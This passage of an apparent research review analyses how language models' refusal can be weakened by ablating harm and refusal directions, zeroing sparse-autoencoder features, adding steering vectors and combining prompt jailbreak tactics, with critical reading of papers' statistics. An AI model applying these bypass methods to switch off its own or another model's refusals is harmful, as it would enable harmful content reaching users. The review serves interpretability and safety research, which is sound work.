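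If the two signals contribute separately to one score, their effects add in log-odds, as in the earlier threshold example. If either signal can cause refusal alone, the two are redundant. If the signals form a chain, weakening them only partially can produce almost the same four numbers as redundancy, so a researcher needs to weaken the signals by several different amounts to distinguish a chain from redundancy.

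If the harm signal is one of several inputs to the refusal signal, removing the harm signal would stop only some refusals. Removing the refusal signal would stop nearly all of them, so removing the harm signal as well would have little further effect. In an example from Yeo and colleagues that fits this prediction, suppressing Gemma's harm features had much less effect when words added to the prompt had already suppressed its refusal features.

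### Weakening both signals together

*Differentiated Directional Intervention* (Zhang and Sun, AAAI 2026) reports results for all four conditions on Llama 2 7B. Zhang and Sun weakened what they call a harm-detection direction and a refusal-execution direction, separately and together. The table shows the attack success rates with the standard prompt format and a simplified one, next to two of the earlier predictions.

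| Test | Neither | Harm only | Refusal only | Both | Independent action | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, standard | 0% | 11.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% | 13% | undefined |
| AdvBench, simplified | 0.2% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 97.9% | 22% | 74% |
| HarmBench, standard | 7% | 35% | 73% | 92% | 81% | 95% |
| HarmBench, simplified | 1% | 49.5% | 67% | 95% | 83% | 99% |

On AdvBench, the joint effect is far larger than either separate effect, and chance can't reasonably explain the gap in percentage points. The log-odds comparison is much less certain, because the unaltered model answered only one of 520 requests in the simplified format, and the 95% interval around that rate allows predictions from 33% to 99%. On HarmBench, the joint result is higher than independent action would predict but lower than the log-odds prediction, so a simple threshold could explain it.

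With the standard format, the unaltered model's StrongREJECT score was 0.015. Weakening the harm direction raised it to 0.115, weakening the refusal direction raised it to 0.369, and weakening both raised it to 0.750. If the separate gains added, weakening both would have given 0.469.

The main reason for caution is that weakening the refusal direction alone succeeded on 1.3% of AdvBench requests but 73% of HarmBench requests. Differences between the requests are unlikely to explain all of this gap, because the unaltered model answered few requests in either set. The directions may also have differed between tests, since the team took them from one collection of prompts and tested them on others.

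The comparison does not isolate the effect of combining the two directions. Zhang and Sun chose the strengths that gave the pair its highest success rate, but their main text reports no separate search for the best strength of each direction alone. A single direction may therefore look ineffective only because the change was too weak. The main text also reports no test that replaces one of the two directions with a random one, and no test of a single-direction change matched in size to the pair's.

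The controls varied how the two directions were changed. Two other versions that also changed both directions succeeded on 63% and 9% of AdvBench requests with the standard format, so weakening both signals is evidently not enough by itself. Reversing the order of the two changes cut success to 2.11%, exactly the rate for changing the refusal direction alone with the simplified format. Changes confined to two perpendicular directions would give the same result in either order, so these directions probably overlap. If they overlap heavily, changing both may amount to a larger change along one direction.

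The pair also has a smaller advantage over a well-chosen single direction. Zhang and Sun compare their pair's 93.0% on HarmBench, in the simplified format, with the 79.9% that Arditi and colleagues got from Llama 2 7B without its system prompt. On Qwen 7B, the pair led the single direction by only 4 to 5 points.

Wu and colleagues also compared suppressing the harm and refusal signals separately with suppressing both, on three models and two sets of requests. Suppressing both worked better than suppressing either one alone in only one of the six comparisons, on Llama 3.1 8B, where it reached 90%, against 80% for refusal alone and 24% for harm alone. On Qwen2.5 7B, with one set of requests, suppressing refusal alone reached 94% and suppressing both reached 64%. The team suggests that a model needs its sense of what a harmful request means to answer it well. However, all six figures for suppressing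 both are identical to those the paper gives for SCAV, an earlier attack used as a baseline, so they may not come from a separate test and deserve little weight.

### What would overturn the two-signal account

The account describes a chain in which the harm direction affects the refusal direction in later layers, so finding that effect would not refute it. An equally strong reverse effect would be a serious problem. If removing the refusal direction also weakened the model's recognition of harm, the two would look more like parts of one signal. Wollschläger and colleagues found such two-way effects between perpendicular refusal directions, so the low cosine similarity on Llama 2 does not rule them out.

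The test has to include the instruction tokens. A transformer's attention draws only on earlier tokens, so changing the formatting after a request cannot alter the activation at the end of the request. A researcher would need to remove the refusal direction throughout the prompt and then check the harm reading in later layers. Zhao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the harm reading would survive. After they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of answering harmful requests, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed.

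The cosine between a harm direction and a refusal direction is a poor guide to whether the two signals are separate, because it depends on where and how researchers compute the directions. Wu and colleagues found a cosine of about −0.9 in early layers, but in deep layers it was close to that of random pairs. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 when both directions were taken at the end of the instruction, which he attributes to overlap between the prompts used to compute them. The cosine was only 0.16 when he compared the same harm direction with a refusal direction taken further downstream.

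The refusal signal may also lack a single direction of its own in some models. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, searched small Qwen models for a direction that tracks the decision to refuse separately from harm. No direction scored above 0.73 at predicting refusal, and none could steer it, although a probe on the whole activation scored about 0.85. SmolLM2 1.7B, from another family, did have such a direction. Refusal in the Qwen models could still be distinct from harm but spread over several directions. If so, removing one refusal direction and one harm direction would leave part of the refusal signal in place, and any extra effect of removing the harm direction would not show that harm has its own route to refusal.

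## Sets of features and the backups behind them

If refusal in some models is spread over many directions, searching a large pool of small components might find parts of it that searching for one or two directions misses. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of SAE features that stop refusal when zeroed. Many of the features in these sets were inactive when the model ran normally. The team concluded that these features are backups that become active when other features are zeroed. If so, zeroing the features together has an effect that zeroing them separately cannot have.

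### From a large pool to the needed features

The team ran a separate search for each of 861 harmful prompts. They first collected the features in each layer whose directions were closest to the model's refusal direction, adding more until setting them all to zero made the model answer. They then pruned the pool by tracking how likely the reply was to begin with "I", a common first word of a refusal.

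The team zeroed the whole pool, then let small random groups of features run normally again, one group after another. If restoring a group changed the probability of "I" by more than a set fraction, they listed its features as needed. They repeated the pruning with three random orders and kept only the features listed every time, which helps weed out those that merely shared a group with an important one.

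Because this method tests features while others are missing, it can find features that matter only then. It may also select features that hardly matter. With most of the pool zeroed, "I" may be very unlikely, so a rise in its probability from 0.1% to 0.2% would count as a 100% change even though the model would still almost never refuse.

Zeroing the needed features made Gemma answer 33% of the prompts and Llama 70%, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. Without intervention, Gemma answered 4 prompts and Llama 71. (The paper labels these two figures success rates, but they are almost certainly counts, because a 71% baseline would mean that the attack slightly lowered Llama's rate.) Across all prompts, the sets contained 2,538 distinct features on Gemma and 110 on Llama.

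As a control, the team zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen active features for each prompt. Gemma then answered 5 prompts and Llama answered none, presumably not counting the 71 that Llama answered anyway. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports a similar contrast on Gemma 2 9B. Zeroing 250 features aligned with its direction for refusing harmful requests cut those refusals from 100% to 55%, while zeroing random features changed nothing. The effect therefore depends on which features are zeroed, not just how many.

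These sets are still a poor way to jailbreak a model. Each one comes from a search on the same prompt it is then tested on, so the success rates don't measure how well the sets work on new prompts. Even with that advantage, the 33% success rate on Gemma is far below the 78.6% that Wollschläger and colleagues got on the same model by removing one standard direction, although they used different requests. Work from October 2026 reports that zeroing a single feature can flip up to 82.5% of refusals.

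The intervention also made Llama much worse at predicting text. On a broad sample of text, its average loss rose from 2.46 to 3.35, which means that the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 59%. Removing the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46, yet Prakash and colleagues describe the loss after their intervention as slightly higher than that. On Gemma, the loss rose much less, from 3.40 to 3.55.

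### Features that are silent until others go

The team found that 1,656 of the needed features on Gemma and 77 on Llama were inactive on the prompts in question. Zeroing a feature that is already at zero should do nothing, so they removed the inactive features from the sets and repeated the ablation. The number of prompts on which it succeeded fell to 103 on Gemma and 372 on Llama.

| Features zeroed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
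|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 8% |
| Active needed features | 12% | 43% |
| Active and silent needed features | 33% | 70% |

A two-feature example shows how a backup could produce this pattern. Suppose feature A has an activation of 10 on a harmful request, and feature B has an activation of 8 − A, or zero if that is negative. The model refuses when A + B is more than 5.

| Removed | A | B | A + B | Result |
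|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | Refuses |
| A | 0 | 8 | 8 | Refuses |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | Refuses |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

Removing either feature alone looks harmless, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. B is especially easy to miss because, when the model runs normally, it looks just like a feature unrelated to refusal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measuring single components in an unaltered model cannot always distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant component. The difference appears only after the main component is removed.

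If removing only the silent features has no effect, then under every prediction method, success should stay at 12% on Gemma and 43% on Llama when they are removed along with the others. The observed rates of 33% and 70% are well above that, so the combined effect would be synergistic on every scale.

The paper doesn't give a success rate for removing the silent features alone. The team describes zeroing only those features and discarding the prompts on which this had no effect. Taken literally, this means that it did affect other prompts, but zeroing a feature that stayed silent can't change anything. Some features may be silent while the model reads the prompt but active while it writes the reply. For example, removing a feature that normally fires on the words "I cannot" could weaken refusal even if that feature isn't a backup for anything.

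### The hydra effect

Prakash and colleagues link their finding to earlier work on self-repair, in which later parts of a network make up for the loss of earlier ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then promoted the original answer more strongly, and late MLP layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the answer's lost support. The team left open whether individual features behave the same way.

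Gong and colleagues give a cleaner example from GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model. In one test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, and the model has to name the person John gives a drink to. Three attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, help the model choose "Mary". Removing all three lowers Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their contribution. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals combined.

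To check that the backups cause the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and froze the backups at their normal outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57. Zeroing a silent feature also holds it at its normal value, so Prakash and colleagues' comparison is a reasonable way to look for backups. But Gong and colleagues also froze randomly chosen heads as a control. The equivalent for refusal would be to zero the active needed features together with random silent ones. The random features in the refusal study were all active, so that control can't show whether these particular silent features matter or whether blocking any large group of silent features would have the same effect.

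### Backups, or side effects of the edit?

Another reason for doubt is that about 72% of the silent features on Llama became active at the marker that opens the text, before the user's request. Activation at this marker can't depend on the request that follows, so these features are responding to the ablation itself. Removing the same active features would also switch them on for a cake recipe request. They could still support refusal, because later tokens draw on the opening marker. In an earlier study with several of the same researchers, Yeo and colleagues excluded this token because its activations were abnormally large and uninformative.

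The evidence that the backups are real is stronger for Gemma, where the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens. When Prakash and colleagues artificially increased the activation of the features that fire at the opening marker, Gemma warned that meditation was potentially harmful and, at a higher strength, refused to explain how to make pasta. These features can evidently push the model towards refusal. Llama mostly repeated itself and wrote "no" before its output became incoherent, which is weak evidence. The paper reports no comparison with random features raised by the same amount.

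Garbled replies can also reduce the number of successful attacks, even if refusals don't return. The team gives one example in which the model replies safely when the silent features stay in place. But the totals of 103 and 372 count only successful attacks, so they don't distinguish refusals from garbled replies. Because the ablation damaged Llama's text prediction so much, some of the difference between the totals might come from garbled replies.

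Even ordinary self-repair is less tidy than the two-feature example. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads from several model families and found that the recovery was incomplete and varied widely between tokens, sometimes overshooting the original effect. They attribute possibly 30% of the recovery to normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size before the model uses it. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so normalisation amplifies whatever is left, even if no backup switches on.

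Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. Instead of deleting the main signal outright, they weakened it by degrees and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict:

contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on it, and γ is fixed for each component. The relationship was nearly linear within the signal's normal range. Of 81 components, 52 had a reliably negative γ, so their contribution rises as the main signal weakens. In the clearest cases, the component already works against the verdict during normal operation, and removing the main signal only stops this opposition.

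That account could also fit the silent features, because an SAE sets weak activations to exactly zero. In the two-feature example, 8 − A rises steadily from −2 to 8 as A falls from 10 to 0, but B stays at zero until A drops below 8. A smooth change inside the model can therefore look like a feature switching on. Gradually weakening the active features and measuring the response in both the model and the SAE would show which description is right for refusal. In both cases, the effect of removing one component alone understates its importance.

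### What the interaction model measures

After finding the silent features, Prakash and colleagues looked for further features that interact with the needed ones. They used a factorisation machine, a type of classifier that scores pairs of inputs as well as single ones:

ŷ = w₀ + Σ w_i x_i + Σ (v_i·v_j) x_i x_j

The second sum runs over all pairs of features. Here x_i is the activation of feature i, and w_i is its individual weight. Each feature also has a short vector v_i, and the dot product of two such vectors sets how strongly the pair interacts. This lets the model estimate interactions among thousands of features without a separate number for every pair.

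The team trained the classifier on 521 harmful and 521 harmless prompts, and it classified 98% of the test prompts correctly. But the labels recorded whether a prompt was harmful, not whether the model refused it, and the training involved no interventions. The interaction terms therefore describe which features, when active together, help identify harmful prompts, and don't measure causal effects on refusal.

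Yeo and colleagues trained a linear probe on Llama's activations to separate plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones, and it classified 97% of similar prompts correctly. They then tested it on disguised harmful requests that Llama had answered. The probe classified only 3% of these as harmless. It had learned to detect harm, which is a poor guide to whether the model refuses.

A factorisation machine trained on normal runs also can't detect the backups that prompted the search. In the two-feature example, B is always zero in normal runs, so the product of A and B is zero on every training prompt, and the machine can't learn how the two features interact. It would need data from runs in which A was missing.

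Prakash and colleagues used the learned vectors to pick features similar to the needed ones. The resulting sets were larger (2,702 features on Gemma and 556 on Llama), but success was lower, at 31% and 57%. They attribute the drop to leaving out the redundant features. If they are right, the fairer baseline is the active needed features alone, and the added features raised success from 12% to 31% on Gemma and from 43% to 57% on Llama. By that comparison, the factorisation machine helped find more features to remove, though its sets still did worse than those that included the silent features.

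As evidence that the features interact, the team compares the factorisation machine with a linear classifier trained on the same activations. Removing the features with the largest weights in the linear classifier made Llama answer only 101 of the 861 prompts. But the two methods also select features differently. The linear method took the features that best identify harm, while the factorisation machine looked for features resembling ones that already affect refusal. That advantage could explain why the factorisation machine did better, even if the features don't interact.

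The added features don't look like backups on Llama either. Removing them alone bypassed refusal on 330 of the 372 prompts where removing the active needed features had done so. Since removing either group alone was enough on those 330 prompts, neither backs up the other. The two groups more likely form a chain, because removing the added features also shut off 12% of the active needed ones on average and cut the activation of the rest by 81%. On Gemma, removing the added features alone worked on only 8 prompts.

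### How far to trust the features

All of this depends on the SAE's features being meaningful parts of the model. The automatic descriptions of Llama's 110 needed features only modestly support this. They link 7 features to harm, violence or safety and 7 to sexual themes, while 26 concern punctuation or programming and 59 fit no clear group.

The team also labelled features by the categories of unsafe prompt on which they fired, such as privacy violations, and asked three people to assign categories from the descriptions and sample texts. The two sets of labels matched only 13% of the time. This is weak evidence about the refusal features, because 30 of the 70 features in the test were random ones. The activation-based labels were also very loose, since any activation counted, and half of the random features fired on all five categories. A poorly labelled feature can still affect refusal,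 but claims about what it represents are doubtful.

A feature can track refusal closely without causing it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an apology-related feature that fired on 97% of refusals, but strengthening it never made a reply open with an apology. The paper found a causal effect for a different feature, which produces the first word of the refusal, and tested no others in the group this way.

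That paper's SAE explained only half of the variation in the activations it studied. Prakash and colleagues handle the unexplained part by leaving it in place. They subtract only the contributions of the chosen features:

x' = x − Σ z_i d_i

Here z_i is the activation of a chosen feature and d_i is its direction. This avoids the damage from replacing the whole activation with an approximation, but any refusal signal that the SAE missed survives the ablation. That could be one reason the feature sets did so much worse on Gemma than removing a single direction elsewhere. The SAEs for both models also come from versions without chat training. Yeo and colleagues found that such SAEs transfer well enough to chat models, but if refusal forms mostly in later training, as Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3, these SAEs could still miss part of it.

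Features at one layer may also be short-lived. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The size of this correction depends on how much the previous layer contributed. Removing a feature can therefore shrink the next layer's correction, and that change might look like a backup switching on.

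Which features an SAE learns depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for replication with several SAEs. The problem matters for the backups because an SAE might split one signal between two features, with one active when the signal is strong and the other when it is weak. Partly removing the signal would then turn off the first feature and turn on the second, which would look like a backup even though the model contains only one component.

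A replication should test whether the silent features from different SAEs span the same part of the activation space, without requiring the same individual features to reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features which vary between training runs have little effect individually, but reflect groups of directions that do recur. The replication should also test whether removing the whole space the silent features span, together with the active features, weakens refusal more than removing a random space of the same size.

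## Adding combinations of concepts unrelated to refusal

Prakash and colleagues weakened refusal by removing features that support it. Adding a concept to the activations can also weaken refusal, even when the concept has no obvious link to safety. Combinations of such concepts might weaken it more than single concepts do. Two recent papers test combinations, one with random vectors and the other with pairs of SAE features.

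### Why an unrelated concept might weaken refusal

Adding unrelated concepts may bypass refusal because a large added vector can move the activations into a range that training rarely covered. Models learn to refuse from the activations that ordinary prompts produce, so later layers may no longer produce a refusal outside that range. The vector may instead lower the refusal signal itself, either because it points partly against the refusal direction or because its effect on later layers weakens the signal.

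Subtracting the vector instead of adding it helps to separate these explanations. Subtraction should strengthen refusal if adding the vector lowers the refusal signal, but weaken it if displacement is the cause. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered models towards and away from three traits, including power-seeking, while running standard jailbreak prompts. With a prompt that forbids refusal phrases, attack success on Qwen2.5 7B rose by 24.1 points when they added the vectors and fell by 13.1 when they subtracted them, which fits a lower refusal signal. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose by 26.5 points with addition and 6.8 with subtraction, which looks more like displacement. But Llama's attack success was close to zero without steering, so it had almost no room to fall, and the average across the traits would still rise if subtraction weakened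 refusal for one trait and strengthened it for the other two.

Overlap with the refusal direction predicts which traits are risky to add in most of the models that Li and colleagues tested. In five of the six, the cosine between the steering and refusal directions accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much different traits changed the success of one simple attack, but in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B, it accounted for only 2%. Yet when the team removed the overlapping part from the steering vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The remaining change may come from refusal directions that the team did not remove, or from later layers that rebuild the overlap.

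Li and Kasneci therefore searched for a different direction to remove from each steering vector. The search rewarded refusal of harmful requests and penalised loss of the intended steering effect and increases in over-refusal. The table gives average attack success rates (%) over the three traits and seven test settings.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed from vector | Learned direction removed from vector |
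|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

They conclude that most of the loss of safety comes from a separable part of the vector. But removing that part lowered attack success on both Qwen models below the rate without steering. Removing a harmful part should at best restore that rate, so the edit may also add a push towards refusal. For example, suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (0, 1), which does not affect refusal. Removing the vector's part along (−0.71, 0.71) leaves (0.5, 0.5), which pushes towards refusal. The results show that a small edit can cancel the loss of safety, but they are weaker evidence that one component caused it.

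Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, propose an explanation with elements of both. They report that steering Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B towards JSON, a structured data format, makes jailbreaks more successful. In their account, the model's representations of harmful requests move closer to those of harmless ones, and the reply becomes less likely to open with a refusal. JSON output usually starts with a bracket, so a vector that favours this opening makes "I cannot" less probable. A formatting concept could thus compete with refusal without representing anything about harm.

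### Random vectors and SAE features

Random vectors are a good test of displacement because they represent no concept. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave several open models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and added random vectors to the models' activations. The models answered none of the requests without steering, but answered 1% to 13% with random vectors, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over 1,000 vectors and all 100 requests, the rate was 4.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% on Qwen2.5 7B.

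These results are consistent with the earlier controls, in which ablating random directions did not stop most models from refusing. That ablation barely changes the activations, whereas the vectors added here were a large fraction of the activation's usual length.

Most of the replies marked as harmful were real answers to the requests. The judge model counted incoherent replies as safe, and human checkers agreed with its label for 94 of the 100 Llama replies it had marked as harmful. At the steering strength used for the full benchmark, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, fell by less than 1%. Random steering therefore seems able to disrupt refusal at strengths that do little damage to general knowledge.

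Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 SAE features on Llama. On a single request, at the same layer and strength, adding the features succeeded 1 to 4 percentage points more often than adding random vectors. On the full benchmark, both had an average success rate of 4.6%, but they added the random vectors at a middle layer and the SAE features at a later one, where random vectors are less effective on this model. The equal averages may therefore hide an advantage for the features. The advantage on the single request could also be specific to that request.

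Individual features differed much more than these averages suggest. The most effective one worked on 35 of the 100 requests. If all the features were equally effective, the best of 1,000 would be expected to work on only about 13. Direction therefore matters as well as size, although the automatic labels of the most effective features describe ordinary things such as grammar and lists. 817 features worked on at least one request. The paper gives two figures for how many worked on at least five, 353 in the text and 668 in a caption.

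The 30 most effective features did not directly oppose the refusal direction. Their average cosine with it was 0.027, little larger than the typical size for random directions in a space of this many dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the features interfere with the computation that produces refusal. They also found that random vectors had much less effect in late layers, which fits with refusal having largely formed by then. But a near-zero cosine rules out only direct overlap at the layer where the vector is added. Wollschläger and colleagues found that changing one of two perpendicular directions can alter the other in later layers, so these features could still lower the refusal signal there.

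### What the aggregate vector shows

A vector that works on one request usually fails on most others. Korznikov and colleagues report that combining several random vectors that each worked on the same request produces a vector that generalises much better. On the other 99 requests, the compliance rate with the combined vector averaged about four times the rate with random vectors. It rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon 3 7B and roughly doubled to 50.4% on Llama 3.1 70B, but on Qwen2.5 32B the combined vector did worse than random vectors.

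The team describes this as local failures combining into a general attack. However, they compare the aggregate with random vectors in general, not with the vectors it was made from. Those vectors had each succeeded once, and because vectors vary in effectiveness, they would probably do better than average on new requests too. The paper does not show that the aggregate succeeds where its members fail. An aggregate of unselected random vectors is a less important control, since averaging them and restoring the original length only produces another random vector.

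Averaging out noise could explain the improvement without any synergy between the vectors. Suppose each successful vector has a helpful part of size 1, which all of them share, and a random part of size 10, which differs for each vector. Averaging four of them leaves the helpful part at 1 but reduces the random part to about 5, because random parts at right angles to one another partly cancel. Scaling the average back up to the original length then raises its helpful part to almost 2, so the combined vector pushes nearly twice as hard in the useful direction as a single one.

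If averaging explains the result, aggregates from separate batches of vectors should point in similar directions, and a vector along their shared part should work at least as well as any of them. Synergy would instead require that adding the vectors together, each at its own strength, lowers the log-odds of refusal by more than the sum of their separate effects. The paper reports none of these tests. Averaging is more likely, because the final attack adds one vector of a fixed length, and selection alone would give that vector a larger useful part. The failure on Qwen2.5 32B shows that success on one request does not always identify a part that is useful for others.

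### Measuring the interaction between two concepts

The most direct test of synergy between added concepts comes from Peng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, published in July. They studied Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B. For each model, they trained a linear probe on 1,400 pairs of refusals and non-refusals. The probe gives a refusal score:

r(x) = w·h(x) + b

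Here h(x) is the final-layer activation for request x, at a formatting token just after the prompt, and training sets w and b. A higher score indicates a stronger tendency to refuse. The team then added SAE concepts at an earlier layer, let the model continue, and measured how the score changed over 5,000 harmful requests:

Δ_i = average of [r(x) with concept i added − r(x)]

Γ_ij = average of [r(x) with concepts i and j added − r(x)] − Δ_i − Δ_j

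The second quantity, Γ, is the pairwise interaction. Suppose concept A lowers the score by 3, concept B lowers it by 2, and adding both lowers it by 6. Then Γ = −6 + 3 + 2 = −1. A negative value means synergy, zero means the effects add, and a positive value means the concepts interfere. Γ is the interaction contrast from the four-condition design, calculated with a refusal score instead of the share of requests answered.

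A logistic probe of this type estimates log-odds, so its score is less prone than a percentage to the threshold effects that can look like synergy. But these log-odds are for the probe's own training labels, and they may not change in proportion to the model's log-odds of refusing.

Peng and colleagues added each concept at a strength within its normal range on ordinary text. The great majority changed the score by well under 1%. A few lowered it more, by up to about 30% on Llama and Ministral and about 2% on Qwen. These results are evidence against displacement at these strengths, since displacement would make many unrelated concepts lower the score. They do not rule out displacement for the much larger vectors in *The Rogue Scalpel*.

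It is unclear how common or strong synergy is among these concepts. The team screened combinations of Llama's 25 strongest concepts, which would make 300 pairs if it covered them all. The text omits the total number of pairs for the three models, the share with a negative Γ, and the values of Γ.

A negative Γ could also come from a larger dose. If adding concept A lowers the score by 3 at normal strength and by 8 at double strength, then combining A with itself gives a Γ of −8 + 3 + 3 = −2. This is the same false synergy as in the sham drug experiment. The paper doesn't describe comparing Γ with a matched dose of the stronger member or with random pairs of the same size, either of which would help rule this out.

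The team chose its combinations from pairs with strongly negative Γ, so those pairs need retesting. Sampling error is a minor concern with 5,000 requests. If Γ varied between requests with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its mean would be only about 0.014. The greater risk is that the search selected pairs whose Γ depends on quirks of the probe, the SAE or the collection of requests. Recomputing Γ for these pairs with a new probe and requests from another collection would show whether the interactions still appear.

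### From the score to actual answers

Synergy in the refusal score need not produce synergy in behaviour. Suppose the score starts at 9, and two concepts lower it by 3 and 2 separately and by 6 together. A model that refuses whenever the score is above 2 still refuses at 3, so the synergy doesn't change its behaviour. Behaviour can also show synergy when the effects on the score simply add. If the two concepts together lower the score by 5, a model that refuses above 5 would refuse with either concept alone but answer with both.

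The probe also measures only one direction at the final layer, just before the reply begins, so it may capture little more than the reply's opening words. Those words can be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues found that steered models sometimes began with a safety disclaimer and then supplied harmful content.

Peng and colleagues tested whether their measure helps predict answers, but they used prompts based on the concepts instead of adding the concepts internally. For each model, they selected ten combinations with negative Γ and used them in two existing prompt attacks, PAIR and Crescendo. They compared these with three alternatives: the stronger concept from each combination, combinations chosen only by the sum of their concepts' separate effects, and random combinations. On the first query, the combinations with negative Γ had the highest success rate for all six pairings of model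 and attack, 2.5 to 5.6 points above the best alternative.

If all four groups were equally good and the six tests were independent, the chance of a particular group coming first in every test would be about 1 in 4,096. The tests are not fully independent, because the two attacks used the same combinations on each model. If the same group always came first with both attacks on a given model, the chance would be 1 in 64. The lead is therefore probably not luck, but it is small, and on Qwen with PAIR the single concepts overtook the combinations after the first query.

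A combination can beat its stronger member without synergy. The lead over combinations chosen for their summed effects is more informative, since it suggests that Γ improves the prediction. But the team also required the concepts in each negative-Γ combination to fit together in meaning, and describes no such requirement for the alternatives, so more coherent prompts could explain a lead of a few points. The comparison also leaves out the weaker member of each combination, so it cannot show whether the joint effect on answers exceeds what the separate effects predict.

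The paper gives two example combinations on Llama. With PAIR, their final success rates were only 2.0 and 1.5 points higher than those of the stronger concept in each, because all the rates were close to 100%. One combination raised success on the first turn by 28 points, and the other raised success within two turns by 8. The team chose both examples and highlighted a different measure for each, so these gains may not be typical. The combinations also worked on some requests to closed models, including 36% and 24% of those to GPT-5, but the paper does not compare them with the individual concepts on those models.

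Another control shows that the internal refusal score only loosely predicts how models answer prompts. Peng and colleagues repeated their wider attack tests with the concepts that raised the score most, instead of those that lowered it most. Across six attacks, three models and two collections of requests, average success was 64.7% for the original attacks, 68.0% with the refusal-raising concepts and 72.6% with the refusal-lowering ones. The refusal-lowering concepts helped more, but the refusal-raising ones still produced about two fifths as much improvement.

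The missing experiment is to add the concepts internally under all four conditions and score the model's replies, which would show whether a negative Γ corresponds to synergy in those replies.

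## What prompt jailbreaks do inside the model

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two ways in which prompts defeat safety training. The first is competing objectives. Models are trained to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two aims against refusal, for example by demanding that the reply open agreeably. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in code or in a rare language without having learned to refuse it there. The paper also reports that prompts combining several tactics often worked better than prompts that used only one.

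The two failures suggest different internal effects. The model should still recognise a request as harmful when competing objectives stop it from refusing, but it may not recognise the harm at all when generalisation fails. Wei and colleagues judged prompts by the model's replies, so it took later work on activations to check for this difference.

### Combined tactics in a recent comparison

Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LJ-Bench*, tested 16 models on 630 questions about 76 types of crime, using up to ten kinds of prompt. Three of the prompts combine tactics that Wei and colleagues had studied. The models are older ones, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-mini. For three Gemini set-ups, the paper gives StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 to 1:

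| Type of prompt | Gemini 1.0 Pro, stricter filter | Gemini 1.0 Pro, looser filter | Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Agreeable opening and ban on refusal phrases | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Role-play and ban on refusal phrases | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Dismissal of ethics and ban on refusal phrases | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Simple rewording | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
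| Persona framing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rare languages, best of three | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Repeated rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The combined prompts had no general advantage here. On Gemini 1.0 Pro with the stricter filter, simple rewording did as well as the best combination. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the three combinations scored no higher than the plain request. PAIR did best throughout, but it gets many attempts at each question. In the paper's main results, which use a five-point scale, PAIR and a similar search method scored at least 4.5 in every category of crime on every Gemini and GPT model, except for one score of 4.2.

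These scores also don't show whether the tactics interact. Testing that requires four conditions (neither tactic, each one alone, and both together), and Tseng and colleagues didn't run the two with a single tactic. The persona prompt also mixes tactics itself, since the printed example bans refusal phrases.

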